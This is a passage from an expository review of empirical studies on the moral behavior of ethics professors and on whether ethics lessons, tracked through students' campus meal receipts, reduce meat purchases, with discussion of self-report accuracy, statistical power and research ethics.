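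The most consistent group varied across the other issues. The correlation between attitude and recorded voting was highest among ethicists. For keeping in touch with one's mother, the correlation was clearly highest among the other philosophers, at .45, compared with .13 for ethicists. For charity, it was highest among professors outside philosophy, at .62, and lowest among ethicists, at .33. None of the four views of reflection predicts this pattern. Averaged over all the issues, the correlation was .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for other professors, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

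These averages combine two kinds of evidence. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared attitudes with observed behavior for voting and emails, but with self-reported behavior for charity and mothers. The email results give reason to suspect that correlations with self-reported behavior are too high, so a correlation of .62 for charity and .36 for voting doesn't show that professors are more consistent about charity than about voting.

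### Repeating the survey elsewhere

Schönegger and Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries for their replication, also titled *The moral behavior of ethics professors*. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. On most issues they again found that ethicists did not behave better, but they measured behavior by what professors said they did.

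The researchers who surveyed German-speaking professors also scored answers differently from the American researchers. When the answer was a number, such as a share of income, they gave a point to everyone in the upper half of the sample, whereas the American researchers mostly used fixed standards, such as one vote a year. Splitting a sample in half is fine for comparing groups, but half of the professors lose the point no matter how well they all behave. The scores therefore can't show whether German-speaking professors meet a standard that most American professors miss.

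Philosophers outside ethics reported answering fewer student emails than the other groups, though they disapproved of ignoring them just as much. This difference is hard to interpret after the American test. They may answer fewer emails, or they may be more willing to admit ignoring them.

Hou, Ding and Yu's survey in mainland China also depended on professors' accounts of their own conduct. Its low response rate, about 8%, is another weakness. Even in the American survey, where 58% responded, those who replied were more dutiful than those who didn't, and that difference could be much larger in the Chinese survey. It would distort a comparison between ethicists and others only if it affected the groups differently, but we can't check that without records.

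The German-speaking ethicists did differ from other professors on one issue, eating meat. They held stricter views about it and reported eating less. About 30% said they ate no meat, close to the 27% of American ethicists. Schönegger and Wagner suggest that giving up meat is an effective way to do good and no longer very difficult. They also found that the American and European samples differed far more than ethicists differed from their colleagues, so culture seems to matter more here than being an ethicist.

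The philosopher Andrew Sneddon has asked why reflection might change people's diets but not the rest of their conduct. He considers twelve psychological explanations, one of them from Schönegger and Wagner, and judges three plausible for now. The first is general emotional support for acting on one's judgment. The second is that people can face emotional obstacles to an action when it seems to demand a large sacrifice. For example, someone who believes in giving away a tenth of their income may balk at the sum. The third is social categorization, the way people sort themselves and others into kinds. Vegetarians are a recognized kind of person, with their own restaurants and cookbooks, but there is no comparable word for people who answer every student email.

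All three explain why conduct would change, but the finding is about what people said they did. Ethicists who think eating meat is wrong have more reason than most to understate how much they eat. But the American ethicists' weekly estimates were no less consistent with their reported dinners than other professors' were, and claims to eat no meat held up well. So part of the difference is probably real. Food records or shopping receipts from the same professors would show how much of it is.

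### How accurate self-reports are in other groups

Professors are unusual people, and they knew that researchers were studying their morals. How well do other people report what they do?

Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *Accuracy of self-reports on donations to charitable organizations*, compared what members of a Dutch survey panel said they had given to one health charity with the charity's records. People claimed to have given significantly more than they had, but reported and recorded amounts were very strongly correlated, so the self-reports ranked donors well. This is far better than the email result. One reason may be that a gift to a named charity is a definite event with a specific amount, while few people have ever counted what share of their emails they answer.

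However, the overstatement was larger among people who were more educated, religious or inclined to give socially desirable answers, and smaller among people with higher incomes. Suppose graduates and non-graduates each give €100 a year, but graduates report €130 and non-graduates €110. A survey would then wrongly show that graduates are more generous. This is a serious problem for studies of moral knowledge in the general public, because people who score high on a test of moral reasoning are often better educated. If education makes people overstate their gifts, moral knowledge will seem to increase generosity even if it does not. The problem is smaller in a comparison of professors, who nearly all have the same level of education.

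People seem to find it harder to report what share of their income they give than to report a single gift. In a consultancy's survey of more than 1,100 American donors, described in NonProfit PRO's *Average American Donor Thinks They Give More Than They Do*, donors believed they gave about 4.6% of their household income, but the average was 1.22%. The 1.22% excludes gifts to local places of worship, so the gap would be smaller for donors who counted those gifts in their estimates. The 2009 survey also asked professors what percentage of their income they gave away, and one answered 500%.

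Tax records often contain figures that taxpayers reported themselves. *Reducing Evasion Through Self-Reporting* found that claims rose substantially when people had to give less detail to deduct donations of goods, and that half of the increase was evasion. In Denmark, the errors were mostly donations that people failed to claim. Gillitzer and Skov, in *Evidence on unclaimed charitable contributions from the Introduction of third-part information reporting*, report that a random audit found almost no overclaiming. When the authorities began filling in donations automatically in 2008, the number of deductions doubled and their value rose by 15%, although people had not started giving more. Many donors had apparently never bothered to claim. A researcher who uses tax data to check survey answers therefore needs to know who supplied the figures and what they stood to gain.

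Cheating should be the hardest conduct to predict from what people say about themselves, since people who cheat might also lie about it. *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty* asked people how willing they were to take ethical risks, then measured their dishonesty, and found that the answers predicted it. They would not have done so if all dishonest people had described themselves as honest, so at least some dishonest people report their dishonesty truthfully.

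That result seems to conflict with the American survey, in which philosophers who gave more suspicious answers condemned dishonesty more, but the two studies asked different things. People who say they might take an ethical risk are admitting something about themselves, whereas they can condemn dishonesty without admitting anything. If this explains the difference, researchers who want to predict cheating should ask people what they would do rather than what they disapprove of.

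### Asking better questions

The 2009 survey suggests several ways to get more accurate answers. Testing them properly would require randomly assigning people to different wordings, which Schwitzgebel and Rust did not do.

The first is to ask about a recent occasion instead of a typical week. One occasion reveals little about any one person, so researchers need more people. With roughly 190 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference in meat dinners between ethicists and other philosophers was about 19 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to ten points would take about 700 people in each group, more than twice as many ethicists as the researchers contacted. Asking about the last three dinners would be an easier way to gain precision, though memory gets worse with each day.

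Where possible, researchers should ask people to check a record instead of relying on memory. The survey asked professors to take out their driver's licenses and look for an organ donor symbol. About two-thirds of each group reported having one. Nobody verified their answers, but any wrong answers are unlikely to be due to forgetting. Someone studying donations could ask people to open last year's bank statements before they answer.

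Questions should also define their terms. The wording "emails from students, including students you have never met" would have removed the main doubt about the email result, and a question about charity should specify whether gifts to a church count. It is also better to ask for dollar amounts and calculate the percentage afterwards.

The question about attitudes needs to be worded as carefully as the question about conduct. When Schwitzgebel and Rust asked what percentage of income a typical professor should give, the answers correlated with reported giving in every group. When they asked how good it is to give 10%, the correlation was about zero. Nearly everyone can agree that giving 10% is good without thinking that they ought to do it. Asking what people should do, in the same units as what they did, tests consistency more fairly. But using the same units also makes it easier for people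 to match their second answer to their first, so the high correlations may be partly artificial.

For sensitive topics, researchers can make individual answers impossible to identify. Holbrook and Krosnick used one such method, the *item count technique*, to study reports of voting. Researchers give half of the sample a list of, say, four harmless activities and ask only how many they have done. The other half gets the same list with voting added. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.8, about 70% of people voted, and nobody has had to admit that they didn't. But the method gives only a group figure, so it can't show whether the people who think voting is a duty are the ones who vote.

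Finally, researchers who can obtain records for only part of a sample can use them to correct the overall figure for the rest. Suppose a check on 200 people finds that all members of a society say they are members, and that 40% of non-members say so too. If 76% of a larger sample claim to be members, the true figure is about 60%, because false claims by 40% of the non-members add the other 16 points. Researchers have to work out the correction separately for each group. If ethicists and chemists exaggerate to different degrees, applying one correction to both would create a false difference between them or hide a real one.

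## Comparing ethicists with other professors through records and observation

Researchers can also study conduct without asking anyone about it. Schwitzgebel and several collaborators compared ethicists with other philosophers by checking library catalogs, payment lists and voting registers, and by watching how audiences behaved at conferences. These methods leave people no chance to exaggerate, but researchers have to make assumptions about who did what, and why.

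### Missing library books

In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?*, Schwitzgebel tested whether ethics books disappear from libraries more often than other philosophy books. He started with books that a leading philosophy journal had reviewed between 1990 and 2001 and dropped the better-known ones, so that most borrowers would be specialists or advanced students. This left 126 ethics titles and 149 others. In late 2006, he and an assistant looked up every copy in the online catalogs of 32 American and British academic library systems.

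Of the 778 ethics books that were off the shelf, 66 (8.5%) were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 52 of the 910 other books (5.7%). The difference is 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.2), or about 22 more ethics books than expected at the lower rate.

The catalogs showed which books were missing, but not who had them. A student may have taken an ethics book, or a reader may have put it back on the wrong shelf. The comparison assumes only that innocent losses are equally common for ethics books and other philosophy books. That could be false if, for example, ethics books are more pleasant to read and people take them to the beach more often, where they could lose them. Several philosophers suspected law students, who presumably borrow more ethics than other philosophy. But in the four law libraries in the study, 11 of the 157 ethics books off the shelf (7%) were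 missing, slightly less than the rate for ethics books overall.

A second study, of classics written before 1900, found a wider gap. Among books that were off the shelf, 16.7% of the ethics books were missing, compared with 8.4% of the others. For Mill's *Utilitarianism*, the figure was 31%. Undergraduates probably borrow many of these books, so this study is weaker evidence about professors.

### Fees and manners at conferences

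From 2006 to 2008, the Pacific Division of the APA relied mainly on an honor system to collect registration fees, which were $50 to $60 for members who registered early. In *Are Ethicists Any More Likely to Pay Their Registration Fees*, Schwitzgebel (2013) compared the names on the meeting programs with the list of people who had paid. He found that 74% of participants in ethics sessions and 76% of participants in other sessions had paid.

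Treating an unpaid fee as free riding assumes that the person attended and that the payment list is right. Schwitzgebel estimates that about 95% of the people on the program attend. If the other 5% stayed away and paid nothing, then about a fifth of those attending skipped the fee, rather than the quarter that the raw figures suggest. A payment list can also omit someone or spell a name differently. When a reader of his blog objected that some people give up because the registration line is too long, Schwitzgebel replied that such excuses matter only if they apply more to one group than to the other. The same reasoning applies to most errors in the list.

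Schwitzgebel's blog post *Ethicists No More Likely Than Non-Ethicists to Pay Their Registration Fees* (2012) gives preliminary figures for the main program and for the group program, which consists of sessions run by affiliated societies. Of the people on the main program, 77% had paid, compared with 65% of those who appeared only in the group program, where ethicists were overrepresented. Ethicists and others paid at the same rate within the main program and at nearly the same rate within the group program (65% and 64%). The small overall gap between ethicists and others therefore seems to come from the kind of session they appeared in.

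Schwitzgebel, Rust and colleagues (2011), in *Ethicists’ Courtesy at Philosophy Conferences*, recorded whether audience members talked during presentations, let the door slam or left litter behind. Audible talking was rare, with 15 instances in 1,476 audience-hours (one person sitting for one hour) of ethics sessions and 12 in 1,324 audience-hours of other sessions. Audience members left cups behind at a rate of 17% in ethics sessions and 18% in other sessions, and left trash at a rate of 12% in both.

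People slammed doors less often in ethics sessions when the researchers pooled all entries and exits, but not when they compared sessions. In the pooled data, people let the door slam 18% of the time in ethics sessions and 24% of the time in the others. But slams within a session are not independent, perhaps because a stiff door slams behind everyone. When the researchers compared sessions, the median slam rate was 18% for ethics and 15% for the rest.

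Audiences in ethics sessions also include people who are not ethicists, so comparing audiences understates any real difference between ethicists and others. If ethicists made up 60% of the audience in ethics sessions and 30% in other sessions, and left trash ten percentage points less often than everyone else, the two audiences would differ by only three points, because their shares of ethicists differ by only 30 points. The fee study has a milder version of this problem, because Schwitzgebel classified participants by the titles of their talks.

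### Votes in state registers

In many American states anyone can look up whether a person voted, though not how. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2010), in *Do Ethicists and Political Philosophers Vote More Often Than Other Professors?*, matched professors' names from university websites in five states with voters registered within 50 or 60 miles. Among tenure-track professors, ethicists had cast 0.95 recorded votes a year, other philosophers 1.01 and professors in other fields 0.98. (In the same researchers' later analysis, all three averaged about 1.1.) Political scientists averaged significantly more, at 1.10, which shows that the method can detect a difference between professions.

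The weak point of the voting comparison is how it matched professors to voting records. Schwitzgebel and Rust dropped the 14% of professors whose names matched more than one voter, and they found no record for 22% of ethicists and 29% of other philosophers. Counting a missing record as a failure to vote would have made ethicists look more dutiful than other philosophers. But the gap in missing records came almost entirely from research universities. When the researchers looked up the professors there who had no record, more than three quarters had recently arrived, showed signs of a foreign background, lived elsewhere part of the time or were dead. The gap disappeared when these people were excluded.

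### What colleagues think

Colleagues see behavior that records do not capture. For *The Moral Behaviour of Ethicists* (2009), Schwitzgebel and Rust set up a table at a philosophy conference, offered chocolate to anyone who would fill in a short questionnaire, and collected 277 questionnaires. Some people took chocolate without filling one in, and the researchers regretted that they could not study this systematically.

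Half of the questionnaires asked about ethicists in general. Of the people who answered, 35% thought ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, 46% about the same and 19% worse. Such answers may reflect a theory about ethics, or the memory of one ethicist who behaved badly. So the other half asked people to rate the ethicist in their department whose name came next after theirs alphabetically, and then a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology (theories of reality and of knowledge) chosen the same way. The alphabetical rule kept respondents from picking whoever came to mind first.

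Here 44% rated the ethicist higher, 30% rated the ethicist lower and 26% rated the two the same. The difference came largely from ethics specialists, 53% of whom favored the ethicist and 23% the other colleague. Philosophers outside ethics split evenly, at 38% each way. Ethicists may know their colleagues' virtues better, but group loyalty would produce the same pattern. The ratings didn't depend much on contested norms. Respondents mostly cited qualities such as honesty, fairness and kindness, and only six of their 585 reasons mentioned being vegetarian or vegan.

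### What the studies could have detected

Most of these results are null, meaning that they show no statistically significant difference. A null result is informative only if the study had enough *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The last column of the table gives the approximate difference that each study had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated from the published figures.

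| Conduct | Ethicists or ethics sessions | Other philosophers or sessions | Difference the study would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books missing, of those off the shelf | 8.5% | 5.7% | 3 points |
| Registration fee unpaid | 26% | 24% | 6 points |
| Cups left behind | 17% | 18% | 4 points |
| Trash left behind | 12% | 12% | 3.5 points |
| Doors slammed | 18% | 24% | 9 points or more |
| Votes a year | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.13 votes |

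The fee study would probably have detected a difference if ethicists had skipped payment 18% of the time instead of 24%, but it could easily have missed a drop to 21%. Talking was so rare that even if audiences in ethics sessions had talked half as much as other audiences, the researchers would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

Real differences between professions can be small. *Physician Voting Rates in the 2020 and 2022 US Elections* compared 8,913 physicians with 3.6 million other people and found that, after adjusting for factors such as age, 48.4% of physicians and 45.3% of the others voted in 2022. The gap would have to be about 14 points for a study with 200 people in each group, like the survey of professors, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

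### Pooling seventeen measures

Combining studies makes it possible to detect smaller differences. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 measures, including those above and the email, membership and survey results. For each measure, they calculated the share of observations that violated a norm, such as voting less than once a year or being rated below the midpoint by a colleague. Ethicists violated the norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% interval for the difference runs from ethicists violating norms 1.5 percentage points less often to 0.8 points more often.

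This simple merge weights each study by its number of observations. Talking, doors, cups and trash supply about half the total, while the question about charitable donations supplies 2% of the ethicists' observations. The merge also counts the same audience members once for cups and again for trash. Someone who leaves a cup is probably more likely to leave trash, so the data contain less information than the same number of independent observations would, and the true interval is wider.

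Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore also gave all 17 measures equal weight, which put the rate of falling short at 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers. Both rates are higher than in the merged data because hundreds of hours of silent listening no longer outweigh questions such as blood donation, where about 87% fell short. The difference between the groups could still easily be due to chance. The drawback of equal weighting is that an imprecise measure based on about 115 ethicists counts as much as one based on more than a thousand observations.

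Neither average separates observed behavior from self-reported behavior. Five of the measures are plain self-reports of contact with one's mother, eating meat, organ donation, blood donation and charitable giving. Ten don't rely on what anyone said, and the other two are colleagues' ratings and suspicious survey answers.

| Average share against the norm | Ethicists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
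| Five self-reports | 39.9% | 44.5% |
| The same without charity | 41.5% | 41.2% |
| Ten observed measures | 23.7% | 22.8% |

Ethicists' self-reported behavior is somewhat better than other philosophers', while their observed behavior is very slightly worse, though the observed difference is well within the range of chance. The self-reported advantage comes entirely from the charity question. Without that question, the equal-weighted average of the remaining measures would also tip slightly against the ethicists, at 29.9% to 29.4%. The ethicists' small lead in the published average therefore carries little weight for anyone who doubts what professors say about their donations.

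### Small acts and overall character

Whether someone leaves a cup behind is not a reliable sign of their character. Schwitzgebel describes failing to return a library book as a minor fault and thinks it would be absurd to judge ethicists' characters by it. He and Rust also concede that voting probably correlates poorly with overall moral behavior. They reply that no practical measure is likely to correlate much better, so researchers need many different ones.

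How much this helps depends on how weak the connection is. If ethicists were better people by half a standard deviation, the average ethicist would be better than about 69% of other philosophers. But if paying conference fees had a correlation of only 0.1 with overall goodness, ethicists would pay only about two percentage points more often, a gap far too small for the fee study to detect. If every measure correlated this weakly with goodness, the pooled data should show a gap of a little under two points. That is just outside the published interval, but the interval is too narrow, so a half-standard-deviation difference in character remains possible.

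Ethicists might also behave better in some areas and worse in others. Rust and Schwitzgebel mention one possible cause, *moral licensing*, in which people who have acted well in one way feel freer to act badly in another. For example, an ethicist who has given up meat may feel entitled to ignore an email.

The 17 measures allow a rough test of whether ethicists behave much better than other philosophers in some ways and much worse in others. Each difference between the two groups can be divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. The squares of these numbers should average about 1 if the groups behave alike, and well above 1 if there are large differences in both directions. The average is 1.0 for 16 of the measures. The exception is again self-reported charity, where the difference is almost five times its standard error. Large opposite effects on the acts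 in these studies are therefore unlikely, although there could still be small ones.

Missing books are the only measure on which ethicists did significantly worse than their colleagues, and that result could be due to chance. If there were no real differences, 17 independent tests would still have a 58% chance of producing at least one significant result. The classics study makes chance a less likely explanation, though undergraduates may account for its result.

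Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that they chose measures that were convenient and easy to count, and that they may have missed areas where ethicists behave differently from other professors, such as speaking gently to their children or resisting a false ideology. They also point out that all of this research came from their own group. Other teams ran the later surveys in German-speaking countries and China, but those surveys relied on self-report, so they don't confirm the results from records and observation.

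Some readers thought the null results were too obvious to be worth collecting data on. Schwitzgebel replied to one of them that data are better than armchair judgments about what seems plausible. He still hoped and expected to find a measure on which ethicists clearly behaved better, he wrote in a comment under the blog post *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel, 2009).

### Observing people who have not agreed to it

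Asking for consent would have undermined most of these studies, because people who know that someone is checking whether they pay or litter may behave differently. The researchers had to protect people in other ways, and the need for protection varied. The library catalogs didn't identify borrowers. Voting registers are public, although few voters expect a stranger to compare the registers with a university website. Conference payment records are more private, and disclosing them could embarrass people in front of colleagues.

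The APA's Pacific Division and Schwitzgebel's university review board approved the fee study on condition that he could not identify anyone. A reader of *Ethicists No More Likely Than Non-Ethicists to Pay Their Registration Fees* asked what would stop Schwitzgebel from using a talk's title to find out whether the speaker had paid. He explained that he and an assistant had listed the participants from the public program without the titles. A second assistant wrote a formula that turned each name into a code, then shuffled the list. The APA sent the names of those who had paid to a statistical consulting office, which applied the same formula without knowing what the research was about. Schwitzgebel then looked for matches between the two coded lists. He never learned the formula or saw the names of those who had paid, and he told the office to delete its copy of the names afterwards.

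Replacing names with codes did not guarantee anonymity, because the program list still included details such as gender, role and type of institution. If only one woman from a highly ranked department had chaired a session and had no other role, anyone with the public program could have identified her. Schwitzgebel offered to remove some of these details if the APA wanted more security.

The peer ratings raise a different problem, because the colleagues being rated had not agreed to it. Respondents had agreed to fill in a questionnaire, though they did not know its topic in advance. The questionnaires were anonymous, which limited the harm to any particular colleague.

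The test emails went further because they deceived people and took up their time. Rust and Schwitzgebel admit some embarrassment about sending 3,109 of them. Professors answered about 1,850, which would have taken them around 60 hours in total, assuming two minutes per reply. A smaller study would have wasted less of their time but been less able to detect a difference.

Protecting privacy can also make the results less accurate. A formula that turns names into codes will normally give "Josh" and "Joshua" different codes, so a speaker who registered under a nickname could look like someone who hadn't paid. A researcher with both lists of names could easily spot the mistake, but would also learn which colleagues hadn't paid.

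## Testing ethics teaching against students' food purchases

Randomly assigning students to an ethics lesson avoids the main weakness of comparing professions, which is that ethicists chose their field. If researchers also have records of what the students did before the lesson, they can see whether anyone's behavior changed.

Until recently, few studies had directly tested whether university ethics teaching affects conduct. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel 2013) found only two, both about cheating in a laboratory. In one, 230 business students competed for money by reporting how many words they had found in a puzzle, and threw their sheets away. The researchers retrieved the sheets from the trash and found that 16% of the students had claimed more words than they had circled. Students who had taken business ethics overclaimed about as often as those who hadn't.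 But students weren't randomly assigned to the course, and people who expect to throw their sheets away may not circle every word they find.

Schwitzgebel also reanalyzed records of students' donations at two universities. Philosophy majors gave more often than other students, but their giving didn't rise as they progressed through their degrees. The difference therefore seems to reflect who chooses the major more than the effect of studying it.

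### One lesson and 13,642 receipts

For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran an experiment in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known defender of vegetarianism, expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. But Schwitzgebel, who had found no such effect among ethicists, expected no detectable difference.

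The researchers chose meat partly because students decide whether to eat it at each meal and cash registers record their purchases, which makes the behavior easy to count. Philosophers who write on the topic also mostly agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. A lesson on a more divisive issue might push students in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

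For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. Students read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the animals' suffering. They discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article by Singer about giving money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries. The researchers analyzed data from 1,143 students. Most of the students they excluded had missed the discussion. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

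The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made with their ID cards at campus restaurants. Before seeing the data, they decided to look separately at purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, because even keen meat eaters buy coffee and meatless snacks.

| Share of purchases containing meat | Before the lesson | After | Change in points |
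|---|---|---|---|
| Meat group, $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 45.3% | −6.3 |
| Charity group, $4.99 or more | 51.6% | 51.9% | +0.3 |
| Meat group, all purchases | 28.1% | 24.8% | −3.3 |
| Charity group, all purchases | 27.9% | 28.7% | +0.8 |

Among larger purchases, the meat group's share fell by 6.3 percentage points. A new menu, colder weather or students running out of dining money could have caused this drop. But the charity group ate on the same campus in the same weeks, and its share rose by 0.3 points. Subtracting that change from the meat group's gives an estimated effect of −6.6 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the lesson. The groups don't have to start at the same level, although these did.

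Calculated from the published figures, the 95% interval for the effect is a fall of about 1 to 12 points. That calculation treats every purchase as separate evidence, but 20 purchases of the same chicken sandwich by one student are weaker evidence than 20 purchases by different students. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues accounted for repeat purchases and compared the changes in the two groups, the effect on larger purchases remained statistically significant, but the effect on all purchases was just short of significance.

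The fall in meat purchases came from many students buying meat a little less often. Of the 133 students with at least five larger purchases after the lesson, only one clearly switched from buying meat to buying only vegetarian food.

### How random the groups were

In the spring, the researchers scheduled most of the discussion groups in pairs at the same hour, and students couldn't tell the paired groups apart in the enrollment system. The researchers slowly raised the limit on each group from 5 students to 25, so that students spread across each pair almost by chance. They couldn't do this in the fall, so assignment was less random for the fall courses, which included two-thirds of the students with receipts (333 of 495). Even in the fall, though, students couldn't have known in advance which groups would discuss meat.

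The teaching assistants are a bigger concern. They knew the hypotheses and volunteered for the topic they preferred, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian. There were only nine of them. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical was 27% among one assistant's students and 59% among another's. If a few unusually persuasive teachers drove the result, more students per teacher would not reveal it.

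As a second measure of behavior, the researchers recorded what students bought with a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. Vegetarian or vegan choices made up 18 of 185 in the meat group and 18 of 188 in the charity group, about 10% in both. The voucher result deserves more trust than the receipt analysis because the researchers registered the voucher test in advance, whereas they planned the receipt analysis only after learning that they could get the receipts.

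But the voucher test could easily have missed the effect. Only a third of students used their vouchers, and nine in ten of those students bought meat. If the lesson had reduced the odds of buying meat as much as it did in the receipts, about 12% rather than 10% of the meat group would have chosen a vegetarian meal. A test with fewer than 200 people in each group has little chance of detecting that difference. People may also be more inclined to indulge in meat when a meal is free.

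### A follow-up with and without a film

In the fall of 2019, the same researchers taught meat ethics to every group in three courses, 730 students in total. They published the results in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), which first appeared online in 2021. About half of the students watched the factory-farm film in class. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians this time. For comparison, the researchers used 226 students outside these courses whose ID numbers were next to those of the students with receipts. The comparison students were not randomly assigned, but they had bought meat at nearly the same rate before the lesson.

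| Share of all purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson with film (56 students) | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Lesson without film (57 students) | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| All students who had the lesson (113) | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| Comparison students (226) | 30.7% | 30.4% |

Meat purchases fell by about the same amount whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, so the 2020 result probably didn't depend on vegetarian teachers.

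The film's contribution is less certain. Purchases fell by four points more with the film than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the extra fall was 11.5 points. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but only if one treats purchases by the same student as independent.

The researchers expected receipts from 243 students and got 113, which gave them only a 51% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2020. Low power also inflates positive results, because only a large estimate reaches significance in a small study. The follow-up supports the conclusion that the lesson reduced meat purchases, but its estimate of 6.4 points is probably too high. The earlier experiment's estimate for all purchases was 4.1 points.

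### Comparing what students said with what they bought

Both experiments used codes to link questionnaires to receipts, so the researchers could compare what each student said with what they bought. In 2020, students who agreed more strongly that they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when available tended to make a smaller share of meat purchases. The correlation was −.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. The belief that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated with the share of meat purchases at only −.13.

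The correlation is weak partly because the receipts, like the three test emails, provide too few observations to measure one person's habits well. Students who made larger purchases after the lesson averaged about six of them. The correlation would therefore be well below 1 even if every student followed their plan perfectly.

For the follow-up, the researchers made the question stricter, asking whether students would eat no factory-farmed meat for at least a month or, if that proved too hard, eat it at most once a week. Among those who agreed, 17% of purchases after the lesson contained meat, compared with 26% among those who didn't. Students averaged fewer than two recorded purchases a week, so at the 17% rate, a typical student who agreed would have bought meat on campus about once a month, which the plan allowed. The receipts can't establish who kept the promise, however.

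The follow-up also offered students a pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The teaching assistant left the room, and anyone who wanted to pledge drew a figure on a shared sheet. By this count, 291 of the 751 students present (39%) pledged. On the questionnaire, 248 of 573 (43%) said they had pledged.

Honest answers would produce that gap if 85% of the students who pledged, and 71% of the others, answered the questionnaire. The drawings were anonymous, so nobody can check this. About three-quarters of those who reported pledging said they had kept the pledge, but there was no count to compare with their answers. Pledging also depended on classmates, with rates from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

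The film had no detectable effect on any of these statements. Students who had not seen the film were slightly more likely to pledge (41% against 36%) and to call eating factory-farmed meat unethical (56% against 51%). The receipts suggest that the film might have affected what people ate, but a researcher with only the questionnaires and pledges would have had no reason to suspect this.

Self-reports can also miss a change. Feltz, Caton and colleagues, in *Educational Interventions and Animal Consumption*, compared students at four American universities whose classes did or did not cover animal ethics. The classes weakened students' justifications for eating animals but had no detectable effect on how much meat, dairy and eggs they said they had eaten in the past 24 hours. However, the average consumption score fell from 7.92 to 7.83 among students who studied animal ethics and rose from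 7.21 to 8.04 among the others. The relative fall of about 12% is close to the proportional fall in larger meat purchases in 2020. One day's eating varies so much that an effect of this size could not be distinguished from chance with the study's fewer than 200 students.

### Following students for three years

Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante tested a different lesson in ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. Half of the classes heard a talk of about 50 minutes that ended by encouraging students to eat less meat. Roughly half of the talk covered how meat contributes to climate change, and most of the rest covered its effects on health. Students who responded may have been concerned about the climate or about their own health, so this is only partly a test of moral teaching.

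Their receipts were much more complete than those at Riverside. Students living on campus had to have a meal plan, and participants averaged 485 recorded meals over three years, compared with a median of 26 purchases in the 2020 study.

According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of the taught group's purchases in the first year, but returned to roughly its old level by the end of that year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* instead states that the effect weakened but remained statistically significant throughout the year.

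The longer follow-up supports a lasting effect. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, found an average fall of 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group. The fall was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, but most of this increase came from students leaving the sample. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the falls were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points. Fourth-year students, who left first, seem not to have responded, though there were only 15 of them.

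Before the talk, meat made up 65.5% of the control group's meals and 59.2% of the taught group's. Randomly assigning ten whole classes can easily produce such a difference by chance. The before-and-after comparison corrects for the different starting points, but it is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount over the three years without the talk.

### Newer experiments and the wider evidence

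Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, recorded single meals in Britain. In Edinburgh, people watched a film about either farming's effect on the environment or renewable energy, then received a café voucher. After the farming film, 16 of 22 people chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 5 of 17 after the renewable energy film. The difference is 43 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 15 to 72.

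In Cambridge, the researchers added a film about the ethics of animal farming and offered a formal dinner. Of the 82 students who saw either farming film, 16 chose the plant-based menu, compared with none of the 20 in the control group. The choices of students who saw the ethics film did not differ significantly from those of the control group. Students at each college all saw the same film, so differences between colleges could explain the result, and the researchers did not record who was already a vegetarian. The organization that made the farming films paid for both studies.

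Larger reviews find smaller effects. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarizes a meta-analysis from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, which statistically combined 41 randomized studies that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, meaning that the average person in a treated group would eat less meat than about 53% of a control group. Adding studies that narrowly failed the entry rules raised the average to 0.20, so weaker designs may exaggerate the effect of persuasion. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the openness of the data but objects that the analysis excluded small studies and involved a lot of guessing about effect sizes.

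Measuring people's intentions instead of their consumption can overestimate an effect. *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* reports trials in which a documentary substantially increased people's intentions to eat less meat and animal products but didn't change how much they consumed.

### What receipts miss

The Riverside receipts cover only purchases made with student ID cards at restaurants that listed the items sold. A student who stopped buying burgers on campus but ate them in town would wrongly appear to have cut back, while one who started going to a better vegetarian café elsewhere would disappear from the data, which would hide a real effect.

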